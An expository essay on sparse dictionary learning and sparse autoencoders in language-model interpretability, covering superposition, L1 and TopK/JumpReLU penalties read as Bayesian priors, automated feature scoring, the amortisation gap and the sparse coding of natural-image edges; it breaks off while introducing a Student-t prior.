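# Why sparse dictionary learning yields human-interpretable features

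## What are interpretable features, and why is finding them surprising?

Sparse dictionary learning finds a large set of vectors, called a dictionary, and represents each data point as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each vector is called an atom. The list of weights for a data point is its code, and a code is sparse when most of its weights are zero. The method comes from signal processing and the study of vision. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to the inner workings of language models, where it often finds atoms that people can name, such as ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the Byzantine Empire. This is surprising because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, and it is not obvious why that should produce atoms people recognise.

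### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token. This vector is called the activation, and each entry corresponds to one neuron. The natural first approach to understanding a model, studying its neurons one at a time, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

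Some neurons may be polysemantic without any loss of information. Call a true underlying cause of the data a factor, and suppose a layer of two neurons stores two factors, one per neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both factors but loses no information, since rotating it back restores the original. We would then need to read a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

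Rotation is an incomplete explanation if a network has to represent more factors than it has neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed using small trained networks, a network accommodates the extra factors by giving factors overlapping directions.

An example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, fits three factors into two dimensions. The factors are amounts of red, green and blue, and their directions point 120 degrees apart:

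red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activation is the sum of the three colour directions, each multiplied by the amount of that colour. Both neurons are now polysemantic. The dot product of the activation with a colour's direction gives a reading for that colour. Pure red of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU, the standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the two false readings, so any single colour is recovered exactly. Red and green together, each at strength 1, give readings of 1/2 for each and −1 for the third colour. The ReLU removes the −1, which leaves the right colours at half their strength.

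When all three colours can be present at once, the activation itself can be ambiguous. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation for no colour at all. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give the activation (1/3, 0), so no readout can tell them apart. Sparsity resolves this ambiguity. If at most two colours are ever present at once, the answer must be dark red, because salmon needs all three.

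Sparsity also seems to make networks represent more factors than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five factors of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every factor was always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each factor was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

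These were toy networks whose factors the experimenters had built in, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They argue that this mixing can lower a model's prediction loss. For example, if a model has one on-off neuron and must distinguish four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, the average loss is about 0.7 when the neuron fires on two of the contexts and about 0.8 when it fires on only one.

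### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that activations are sums of a few overlapping directions. In the colour example we knew the directions, but in a trained network we know neither the directions nor the amounts. The usual tool for estimating both is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct its input from a sparse code. It works in three steps.

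1. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, with one coefficient per atom: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c). E is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets.
2. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds up the results: x̂ = Dz + b. The columns of the matrix D are the atoms.
3. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

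The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for a smaller sum. Statisticians can interpret the penalty as a prior belief about how data arise. In the colour example, both descriptions of the point (1/3, 0) reconstruct it perfectly, so only the penalty differs. The coefficients add up to 1/3 for dark red and 7/3 for salmon, so dark red has the lower loss.

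Dictionaries for language models are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations.

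The L1 penalty has known defects. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain that it pushes down the size of coefficients as well as their number, which harms reconstruction. An SAE can also cheat it by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every atom to match, so training typically holds the atoms at length one. Two popular variants avoid the L1 penalty:

- TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.
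- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom, below which the coefficient becomes zero, and penalises L0, the number of coefficients that are not zero.

Both still ask for accurate reconstruction from few atoms and for nothing else.

### What "interpretable" means in practice

The literature uses "feature" for several different things, which makes it easy to assume an answer to the question at issue. Here, a feature is a learned atom together with its coefficient across inputs, and it fires on a token when that coefficient is positive. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a concept in *Position* as a quality that an input may or may not have and that someone can put into words. A feature is interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept.

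Some of the examples that Peng and colleagues collect are impressive. The Byzantine Empire feature fires on English text about Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases for the eastern empire, so it doesn't just match a keyword. An SAE for speeches in the US Congress has a feature for criticism of congressional inaction. Other examples are simpler, such as a feature for things that end in "it".

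A person can label a feature by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they share, but doing this by hand is impractical for millions of features. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated version, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for SAE features. They run the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires. An explainer model then receives 40 short excerpts with the firing tokens marked and writes a description. One feature's excerpts included "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the explainer model described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional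 movement, often a return.

A scorer model then receives the description and new excerpts, and predicts how the feature behaves on them. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens.

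The choice of excerpts affects the result a good deal. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when only their strongest examples are shown. Their human rater, a team member who did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron, therefore judged samples from the whole range of firing strengths. *DECODE* (2026) similarly uses five examples from each of four strength bands. But Paulo and colleagues found that sampling this widely sometimes yields descriptions too broad to mean much.

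Texts on which the feature does not fire matter just as much for scoring an explanation. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly because it covers every real firing and the scoring barely penalized its false positives. More recently, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reported structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate scores, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that pipeline choices dominate the variance of scores. A score therefore depends on the explainer, the scorer and the sampling scheme as well as the feature.

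### Two stronger claims

A high score supports the modest claim that an English sentence predicts when a feature fires. People often infer from this that the feature is a real factor, or that the network uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats these as separate outcomes that need separate tests.

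Researchers can directly check whether a feature is a real factor only on synthetic data, where they know the true dictionary. For language models, Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. As a control, they shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", so they were readable even though they did not reflect anything the model had learned. The remaining features fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code, and the team could not make much sense of them. This suggests that the richer features of the trained model do reflect its training, though the comparison rests on the researchers' own inspection.

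Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's value and observing the model's output. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. The model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens when they set that feature to zero, and when they held features at a high value, it generated text that matched those features' interpretations. This is good evidence because the SAE is trained without any information about what later layers do with an activation, so its training could not have caused a feature's effects to agree with its interpretation.

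Such agreement does not always appear. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, and even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal effect. A successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that is inactive in normal operation.

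### The puzzle, and four links that would solve it

The SAE's loss has no term for people, words or meanings, and a low loss does not guarantee interpretable features. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own atom. Reconstruction would then be perfect and each code would have a single non-zero entry, the sparsest possible, but the atoms would reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues wanted a metric to judge dictionaries by, and tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data. It did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features seemed, so they relied partly on inspecting features by eye.

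Still, the loss is lower for some dictionaries than for others. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures. Both pairs span the same plane, so they reconstruct activations equally well, but their sparsity penalties differ. Suppose all four directions have length one, and "cat" and "car" are perpendicular. A text about cats alone then needs one coefficient of 1 in the first dictionary, but two coefficients of about 0.71 in the second, for a total of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the unmixed pair, provided that cats and cars tend to appear separately and that the network gives each a direction.

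Spelled out in full, an explanation along these lines needs four links.

1. The data arise from few active factors at a time. The intuition is that most patches of an image contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. An SAE is no check on this, since it will return sparse codes for activations of any origin.
2. The network encodes those factors as directions. In favour of this, layers consist largely of multiplication and addition, so a neuron can pick up a factor in one step if the factor lies along a direction. Against it, Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge recent findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.
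3. Sparse learning recovers those directions. This asks for more than reading values off an activation. Shi and colleagues stress that a factor's value can be readable even when the data do not settle which dictionary generated them.
4. The factors are concepts that people have. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as things humans understand. Their example was AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, which might discover some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Such a factor could be sparse, stored along a direction and perfectly recovered, and still mean nothing to the person reading it.

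## What does a sparsity penalty assume, read as a Bayesian prior?

We can make precise the idea that data arise from a few active factors by writing it as a probability model. The SAE's loss is then the negative logarithm of a probability, and its penalty describes which codes are likely before we see the data. This reading is much older than its use on language models. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, and mentioned the probabilistic reading in a figure caption. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) worked it out in full a few months later.

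### From penalty to prior

The model is a recipe for generating a data point x. Draw a code z from a prior distribution, add up the atoms weighted by that code, and add noise:

x = Dz + noise

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every dimension. The probability of x is then higher the closer Dz comes to it (∝ means "proportional to"):

P(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

This is the likelihood. The prior has one factor for each coefficient, which makes the coefficients independent of one another. Statisticians call such a prior factorial:

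P(z) ∝ exp(−βS(z₁)) × exp(−βS(z₂)) × …

Here S is a function that grows as a coefficient moves away from zero, and β sets how fast the probability falls. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a code, given the data point, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the products into sums:

−log P(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + β Σ S(zᵢ) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping the constant leaves

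‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ), where λ = 2σ²β

The code that minimises this expression is the most probable one, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If S is the absolute value, the expression is the same as the earlier SAE loss, apart from the offset b. The squared error comes from the likelihood and the penalty from the prior. The derivation also implies that λ should be larger when the data are noisier or the prior is sharper. In practice, researchers rarely estimate σ and β, and instead adjust λ until the codes are about as sparse as they want.

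Olshausen and Field tried three penalties and got similar results from all of them:

- The absolute value |z| gives a Laplace prior, exp(−β|z|), which has a sharp peak at zero. An SAE with a ReLU cannot produce negative coefficients, so its prior is the positive half of this distribution.
- The penalty log(1 + z²) gives, with β = 1, a Cauchy prior proportional to 1/(1 + z²). Its peak is rounded and its tails are much heavier, so very large coefficients are less surprising.
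- The penalty −exp(−z²) levels off for large z. The matching "prior" never dies away, its total is infinite, and so it is not a probability distribution at all.

The third penalty worked about as well as the others, an early hint that a penalty can be useful without corresponding to a belief about the data.

### One data point under different priors

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. We can write the data point (1, 1) as the sum of the two axis atoms, with coefficients 1 and 1, or as the diagonal atom alone, with coefficient √2 ≈ 1.414. Both codes reconstruct the point perfectly, so they have the same likelihood and only the prior can distinguish them.

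- Under a Laplace prior with β = 1, the coefficients sum to 2 for the axis code and 1.414 for the diagonal code. The diagonal code is more probable by a factor of exp(0.586), or about 1.8 to 1.
- Under a Cauchy prior, the axis code has relative probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the diagonal code has 1/3. The odds are 1.33 to 1 for the diagonal.
- Under a Gaussian prior, only the sum of squares counts. It is 2 in both cases, so the odds are even.

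A third code ranks above both under the Gaussian prior. It uses all three atoms, with coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, whose squares sum to only 1. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) shows the same thing on real data, using 128 waves of different frequencies to represent a 64-sample segment of speech. The Gaussian prior required a far larger number of sizeable coefficients than the Laplace prior.

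The odds in the example also depend on the size of the data point. At (10, 10) they rise to about 350 to 1 under the Laplace prior and 51 to 1 under the Cauchy prior. At (0.1, 0.1) they drop to 1.06 to 1 under the Laplace prior and almost exactly 1 to 1 under the Cauchy prior. The Cauchy penalty is smooth at zero, so for small coefficients it behaves much like a Gaussian penalty.

Suppose the two axes are the real factors, say "French" and "legal", and the data point is a French legal text. The axis code is then the true one, but it is less probable than the diagonal code under both sparse priors. This can happen only if the dictionary contains the diagonal atom. If each factor is independently active in 1% of texts, both are active in one text in 10,000, so an atom for the pair would rarely lower the loss. If most French texts in the data are legal, such an atom would lower the loss much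 more often.

### Priors with a spike at zero

A Laplace prior gives no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero, because it spreads its probability continuously over all values. A more literal model of "most factors are absent" has a spike at zero. Each coefficient is exactly zero with, say, 99% probability, and otherwise comes from a broad distribution. If that distribution is flat between 0 and 10, the prior favors the diagonal code in the example by 990 to 1. The exact ratio depends on the width of the flat range, but every extra non-zero coefficient divides the probability by the same factor, whatever its size. Each non-zero coefficient therefore adds a fixed amount to the negative logarithm, which is the L0 penalty.

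JumpReLU comes closest to this prior. For a single atom of length one, let y be its dot product with the data point. If we minimise the squared error plus a penalty of λ for any non-zero coefficient (the L0 penalty), the best coefficient is y when y is above √λ, and zero otherwise. JumpReLU has the same shape, since it leaves values above its threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With several atoms, the match is exact only if they do not overlap. Under an L1 penalty, the best coefficient is y − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. When λ = 0.4 and y = 1, the coefficient is 1 under L0 but 0.8 under L1. A JumpReLU SAE also learns a separate threshold for each atom, which loosely resembles letting some factors be rarer than others.

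TopK corresponds to a rather odd prior, which gives equal probability to all codes with at most k non-zero coefficients and zero probability to codes with more. This prior is not factorial, because once k factors are active, all the others must be absent.

Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki considered a spike-like prior as early as 2000, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*. They thought a mixture of Gaussians would capture the sharp peak at zero better than their own Cauchy-like prior, but they did not use one because finding the most probable code under it is very difficult. With an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, finding the code is a convex problem that simple methods can solve, which is a large part of the penalty's appeal.

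### What the model takes for granted

Taken literally, an L1-penalised SAE makes several claims about how activations arise:

- Few factors are active at a time, or at least most coefficients are close to zero.
- The factors are independent. Knowing that a text is about Paris would tell us nothing about whether it is about France. The penalty is also a plain sum over tokens, or over patches of an image, so Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the prior treats neighbouring tokens or patches as independent too.
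- The factors add up. One factor contributes the same direction whatever else is present, and anything left over is Gaussian noise without structure. This assumption belongs to the likelihood, so changing the penalty does not remove it.
- All factors are equally sparse. There is one β for the whole dictionary, although Olshausen suggested that each coefficient could have its own.
- All inputs are equally sparse. A prior with 4,096 independent factors, each active 1% of the time, predicts about 41 active factors per input with a standard deviation of about 6. An input with 10 or 100 active factors would be next to impossible, whether it is a full stop or the key word in a complicated sentence.

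The penalty favours codes that fit these claims but does not require them to. If an input really contains 100 factors, an L1-penalised code can use 100 atoms as long as they lower the reconstruction loss by more than they raise the penalty, whereas a TopK code with k = 41 cannot. A false assumption therefore does most damage when two codes reconstruct an activation about equally well and the prior decides between them, which happens often in an overcomplete dictionary.

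### Learning the dictionary is a different problem

So far the dictionary was fixed. The standard way to learn one from a probability model is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the data after averaging over all codes:

P(x | D) = ∫ P(x | z, D) P(z) dz

Olshausen shows that maximising the average log probability the model assigns to the data minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the real distribution of the data. Computing that probability requires an intractable integral over every possible code, so his and Field's algorithm replaces the integral with the integrand's maximum value. For each data point, it finds the MAP code, and then adjusts the dictionary to reconstruct the data better from those codes. An SAE makes the same substitution.

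This shortcut leaves out how much probability surrounds the peak, which is why an SAE can cheat the L1 penalty by lengthening its atoms. Take one-dimensional data, a single atom of length a, and no noise. The coefficient for x is x/a, so the L1 penalty is |x|/a and keeps falling as a grows. The marginal likelihood for the same model is

P(x | a) = exp(−|x|/a) / 2a

The a appears in the denominator because a longer atom spreads the same probability over a wider range of data. This factor gives the atom a best length, equal to the average of |x| over the data. If we leave it out, we have to fix the length by hand, as in SAE training. Olshausen and Field rescaled their atoms during training so that every coefficient kept the same variance. Olshausen called this kind of normalisation "rather ad hoc".

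Lewicki and Sejnowski approximated the missing part by fitting a Gaussian around the MAP code, which adds a term to the objective that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. Long atoms make the reconstruction more sensitive to small changes in the code, which narrows the peak, so the new term penalizes them. When they mixed three or four sparse sources into two dimensions, the method recovered the right directions but estimated the lengths less precisely. On speech, the learned dictionary needed about 2.2 bits per sample, compared with 3.9 for a standard set of waves of the same size.

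We can also compare priors by their marginal likelihood, but not by the SAE loss. The lowest achievable loss always falls as λ falls, so choosing λ to minimise the loss would set it to zero and remove the penalty. Olshausen expected the same problem if his algorithm could adapt its prior, because it would be biased towards flat priors that permit perfect reconstruction. A low SAE loss is therefore no evidence that a Laplace prior suits the data.

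It is less clear how much the shortcut harms the dictionary itself once the lengths are fixed. In a preliminary test, Olshausen replaced the single best code with a Gaussian spread of codes and saw no significant difference in the atoms. Lewicki and Sejnowski reported that the original algorithm tended to break down when noise was low or the dictionary was highly overcomplete. This seems relevant to language models, where dictionaries often have at least eight times as many atoms as dimensions.

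### Does a penalty state a belief about the data?

The derivation above goes from a prior to a penalty. Inferring a belief about the data from a penalty is a further step, and the signal-processing researcher Rémi Gribonval and his colleagues have shown that this inference can be badly wrong.

One problem is that the MAP estimate is only one summary a Bayesian might report. The posterior mean, which averages all codes weighted by their posterior probability, is the summary that minimises average squared error. Gribonval's *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (2011) shows that when we observe an unknown plus Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. Someone who saw only the penalty could therefore mistake the posterior mean under one prior for a MAP estimate under another.

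A penalty read as a negative log prior can imply a very different prior from the true one. Suppose an unknown number is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and we observe it with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior mean for an observation y is tanh(y), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Minimising squared error plus a certain penalty gives the same estimates. This penalty is smallest at 0 and rises towards −1 and +1, so reading it as a negative log prior makes 0 the most likely value, even though the true value is never 0.

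Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, extend the result to linear problems in general, including those with more unknowns than measurements, as with an overcomplete dictionary. They also prove that a posterior mean never assigns the same code to two different data points, provided the prior and the dictionary are not degenerate. An L1 estimate gives the all-zero code to every data point close enough to the origin, so it is not the posterior mean under any such prior, and some other estimate always has a lower average squared error. Exact zeros therefore come from choosing the MAP estimate as well as from choosing a sparse prior.

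The other problem is that typical draws from a Laplace prior are not sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, call a distribution compressible if a few large entries account for nearly all of a long random draw. For a Laplace distribution, their formula implies that the largest 10% of the coefficients carry about 60% of the total squared size, and the largest third carry 90%. For a Gaussian, the usual example of a non-sparse prior, the largest 10% carry 44%, so Laplace draws are only moderately more concentrated.

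Gribonval and colleagues studied how this affects recovering a code of N unknown coefficients from m random linear measurements without noise. If the coefficients are Laplace draws and m is below about 15% of N, ordinary least squares gives a smaller error than any sparse method, even one given the positions of the largest coefficients in advance. Least squares is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, so here a Gaussian prior gives a smaller error than the Laplace prior that matches the coefficients. The sparse method given those positions needs m to be more than 70% of N to get the squared error down to 10%.

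The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues mostly studied had 4,096 atoms for 512 dimensions, a dimension-to-atom ratio of 12.5%. If its codes were Laplace draws and its atoms random directions, L1 would recover the codes less accurately than least squares, which would miss 87.5% of their squared size. This is only a rough guide, because learned atoms are not random directions, but it suggests that when an SAE does recover true factors, they are much sparser than draws from a Laplace prior.

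Gribonval and colleagues trace the success of L1 to two separate conditions. The penalty has a kink at zero, which produces exact zeros in the estimate, and the data are compressible, which depends mainly on how heavy the tails of their distribution are. The common priors combine these properties in different ways:

| Prior on each coefficient | Exact zeros in the MAP code? | Share of squared size in the largest 10% of a long draw |
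|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | No | 44% |
| Laplace | Yes | 60% |
| Cauchy | Generally no | Close to 100% |
| Spike at zero, 1% active | Yes | 100% |

The L1 penalty does much worse on data from its own row, the Laplace, than on data from the Cauchy or spike rows. Gribonval and colleagues prove that for any distribution with infinite variance, including the Cauchy, the relative error of L1 recovery goes to zero as the number of coefficients grows, however small the fixed ratio of measurements to coefficients. L1 also recovers codes from the spike row exactly if few enough coefficients are active.

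Among codes that reconstruct an activation equally well, the L1 penalty still selects the one with the smallest sum of coefficients, whether or not we believe the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. If the data do come from few factors, this often picks out the right ones. The Bayesian reading shows what the penalty would assume if we treated it as a belief, which helps us think about where it might fail. But we can't use the accuracy of the prior to argue that SAEs find real factors, since the L1 penalty can succeed when its prior is wrong and fail when it is right. Gribonval and colleagues also note that a true Bayesian model can quantify how confident we should be in an estimate, while a penalty chosen for convenience cannot.

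### The encoder is a shortcut too

So far we have assumed that we can find the MAP code, but there is no simple formula for it when the dictionary is overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, explain that when atoms overlap, sparse coding uses only those needed for a given input. Whether an atom is needed depends on which others are in use, so the code is a nonlinear function of the data, even though the model reconstructs the data linearly.

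Classical sparse coding runs a new optimisation to find each data point's code. An SAE's trained encoder instead predicts the code in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation done in training is reused for every later data point. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero when N factors are represented in fewer than N dimensions and up to K of them are active at once, where K is at least 2. This holds even when sparse inference could recover every code perfectly. In the argument below, a "reading" is the encoder's value for an atom before the ReLU.

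1. When one factor is active alone, its own reading must be exactly right, and the readings for all the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them.
2. Readings are linear, so when two factors are active their readings add. The first factor's reading is now its correct value plus whatever the second contributes to it.
3. For the sum to be correct, that contribution must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair.
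4. The N factors would then have N completely separate readings. This is impossible, because the readings come from an activation with fewer than N dimensions.

The earlier red, green and blue example is a small case of this. Three colours shared two dimensions, and the readout recovered any colour on its own exactly but returned red and green together at half strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pair but make any colour on its own twice as strong as it should be. A search over codes with at most two active colours would get all of these cases right.

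The theorem establishes that a gap exists but not how large it is. It also concerns perfect recovery of every sparse code, so O'Neill and colleagues see no conflict with earlier proofs that autoencoders can succeed locally or for particular distributions. To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 factors in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and scored each method by the average correlation between the true factors and the best-matching learned ones. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. So a weak encoder can harm the dictionary as well as the codes, presumably because training fits the dictionary to the codes the encoder can produce.

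The effect was smaller on GPT-2. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE and a version with an extra encoder layer on activations from the same GPT-2 layer. With about 40 active atoms per token in each, the extra encoder layer reduced normalised reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051. GPT-4's explanations were at least as good at predicting when features fired for the modified version as for the ordinary SAE. The tests used plain L1-trained SAEs, so they don't show how large the gap is for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

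A smaller gap doesn't always make features more interpretable. Bricken and colleagues, among others, have kept encoders simple partly because a more powerful one might extract features that the language model doesn't use. A single neuron in the next layer can only compute something like one step of the SAE's encoder, so it may not be able to use a factor that takes a long search to find. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too cautious, because a language model's activations come from many rounds of computation, and later layers might do more decoding than one step allows.

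## Does the sparse prior fit natural images?

Researchers have tested sparse priors on photographs since the 1990s, so natural images are a good test of the claim that data arise from a few active factors. Sparse coding finds real structure in them, mostly edges, but the prior fits less well than this success suggests. Edges are also very different from the things people would name in a picture.

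### Independent parts and hidden causes

The neurophysiologist Horace Barlow gave an early argument that a good code should expose the causes of its input. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that the nervous system recodes sensory messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Barlow's code keeps nerve impulses to a minimum by using few for common inputs and many only for rare ones. He argued that such a code also acts as a model of the environment, because choosing it requires knowing which inputs are common.

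Barlow's illustration has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose, for example, that one event makes both A and B fire, an unrelated event makes only A fire, and each event happens in 5% of time intervals. A and B then fire together about ten times as often as they would if they were independent. The code that uses the fewest impulses leaves both outputs silent when nothing happens, fires only X when A fires alone, and fires only Y when A and B fire together. Y therefore fires exactly when the first event happens, and X fires when the second happens without the first. The inputs carry about 15 impulses per 100 intervals, and the outputs carry about 10. The code roughly separates the two causes, using only the frequencies of the inputs.

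Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that he had been wrong to emphasise compression. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, has about a billion neurons, far more than the about two million fibres in the two optic nerves. He now thought the code should make hidden regularities explicit. If its elements are independent, the brain can estimate how often two of them occur together by multiplying their separate frequencies. Barlow linked the aim of making regularities explicit to factor analysis and other statistical methods that look for hidden factors behind data. He also warned that a sparse code with independent elements would be extremely difficult to achieve at the scale of a sensory system.

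Independence does not by itself require sparsity, but Olshausen and Field connected the two through entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The entropies of the individual coefficients add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only if the coefficients are independent. So if a code preserves the information in an image, lowering the individual entropies brings the coefficients closer to independence. One way to lower them is to keep most coefficients near zero most of the time. This works only if a few descriptors from a large set are enough to represent any given image, which Olshausen and Field conjectured is true. Field's *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994) distinguishes compact coding from sparse distributed coding, in which every cell is equally likely to respond over the whole class of images but unlikely to respond to any single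 one.

### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field first tried their algorithm on artificial images whose parts they knew. One set consisted of independently activated pixels, another of gratings (regular stripes across the whole patch), and a third of Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. The Gabor functions overlapped and were not orthogonal. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the true parts in all three cases, so it can find real factors when the data match its assumptions.

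They then used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered these to even out the variance of coarse and fine detail, because the squared error would otherwise mostly reflect coarse detail. The algorithm learned 192 atoms from about 400,000 presentations of 16 by 16 patches. Nearly all the atoms were localised (confined to a small part of the patch), and they were oriented (striped at a particular angle) and bandpass (limited to a range of stripe widths).

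Many cells in V1 respond to patterns with these three properties, and the learned atoms were numerically fairly close to those cells. The atoms covered an average of 1.1 octaves of stripe width, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, instead gave components that spread across the whole patch, and most didn't resemble any known cells in the cortex. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while an edge depends on many pixels lining up. Olshausen and Field also ran PCA on noise images that had the same amount of each stripe width as photographs but with the alignment scrambled, which removes the edges, and the components looked identical to those from photographs. A Gaussian prior has the same limitation,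 so it assigned equal probability to the axis and diagonal codes in the earlier example.

Training also made the codes much sparser. Olshausen and Field measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Kurtosis rose from 7.0 with the random starting atoms to 20 with the learned ones, and the average entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. The penalty produces fairly sparse codes even with random atoms, so only the rise from 7.0 to 20 is evidence about images.

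### How sparse, and how many atoms?

Olshausen and Field chose the prior and the number of atoms in advance, so their experiment can't tell us which prior suits images best or how large the dictionary should be. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, addressed both questions by comparing marginal likelihoods. They used a Student-t prior:

P(z) ∝ (1 + z²/(αs²))^(−(α+1)/2)

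Here s sets the scale and α sets the sparseness. The prior is a Cauchy distribution when α = 1 and approaches a Gaussian as α grows.

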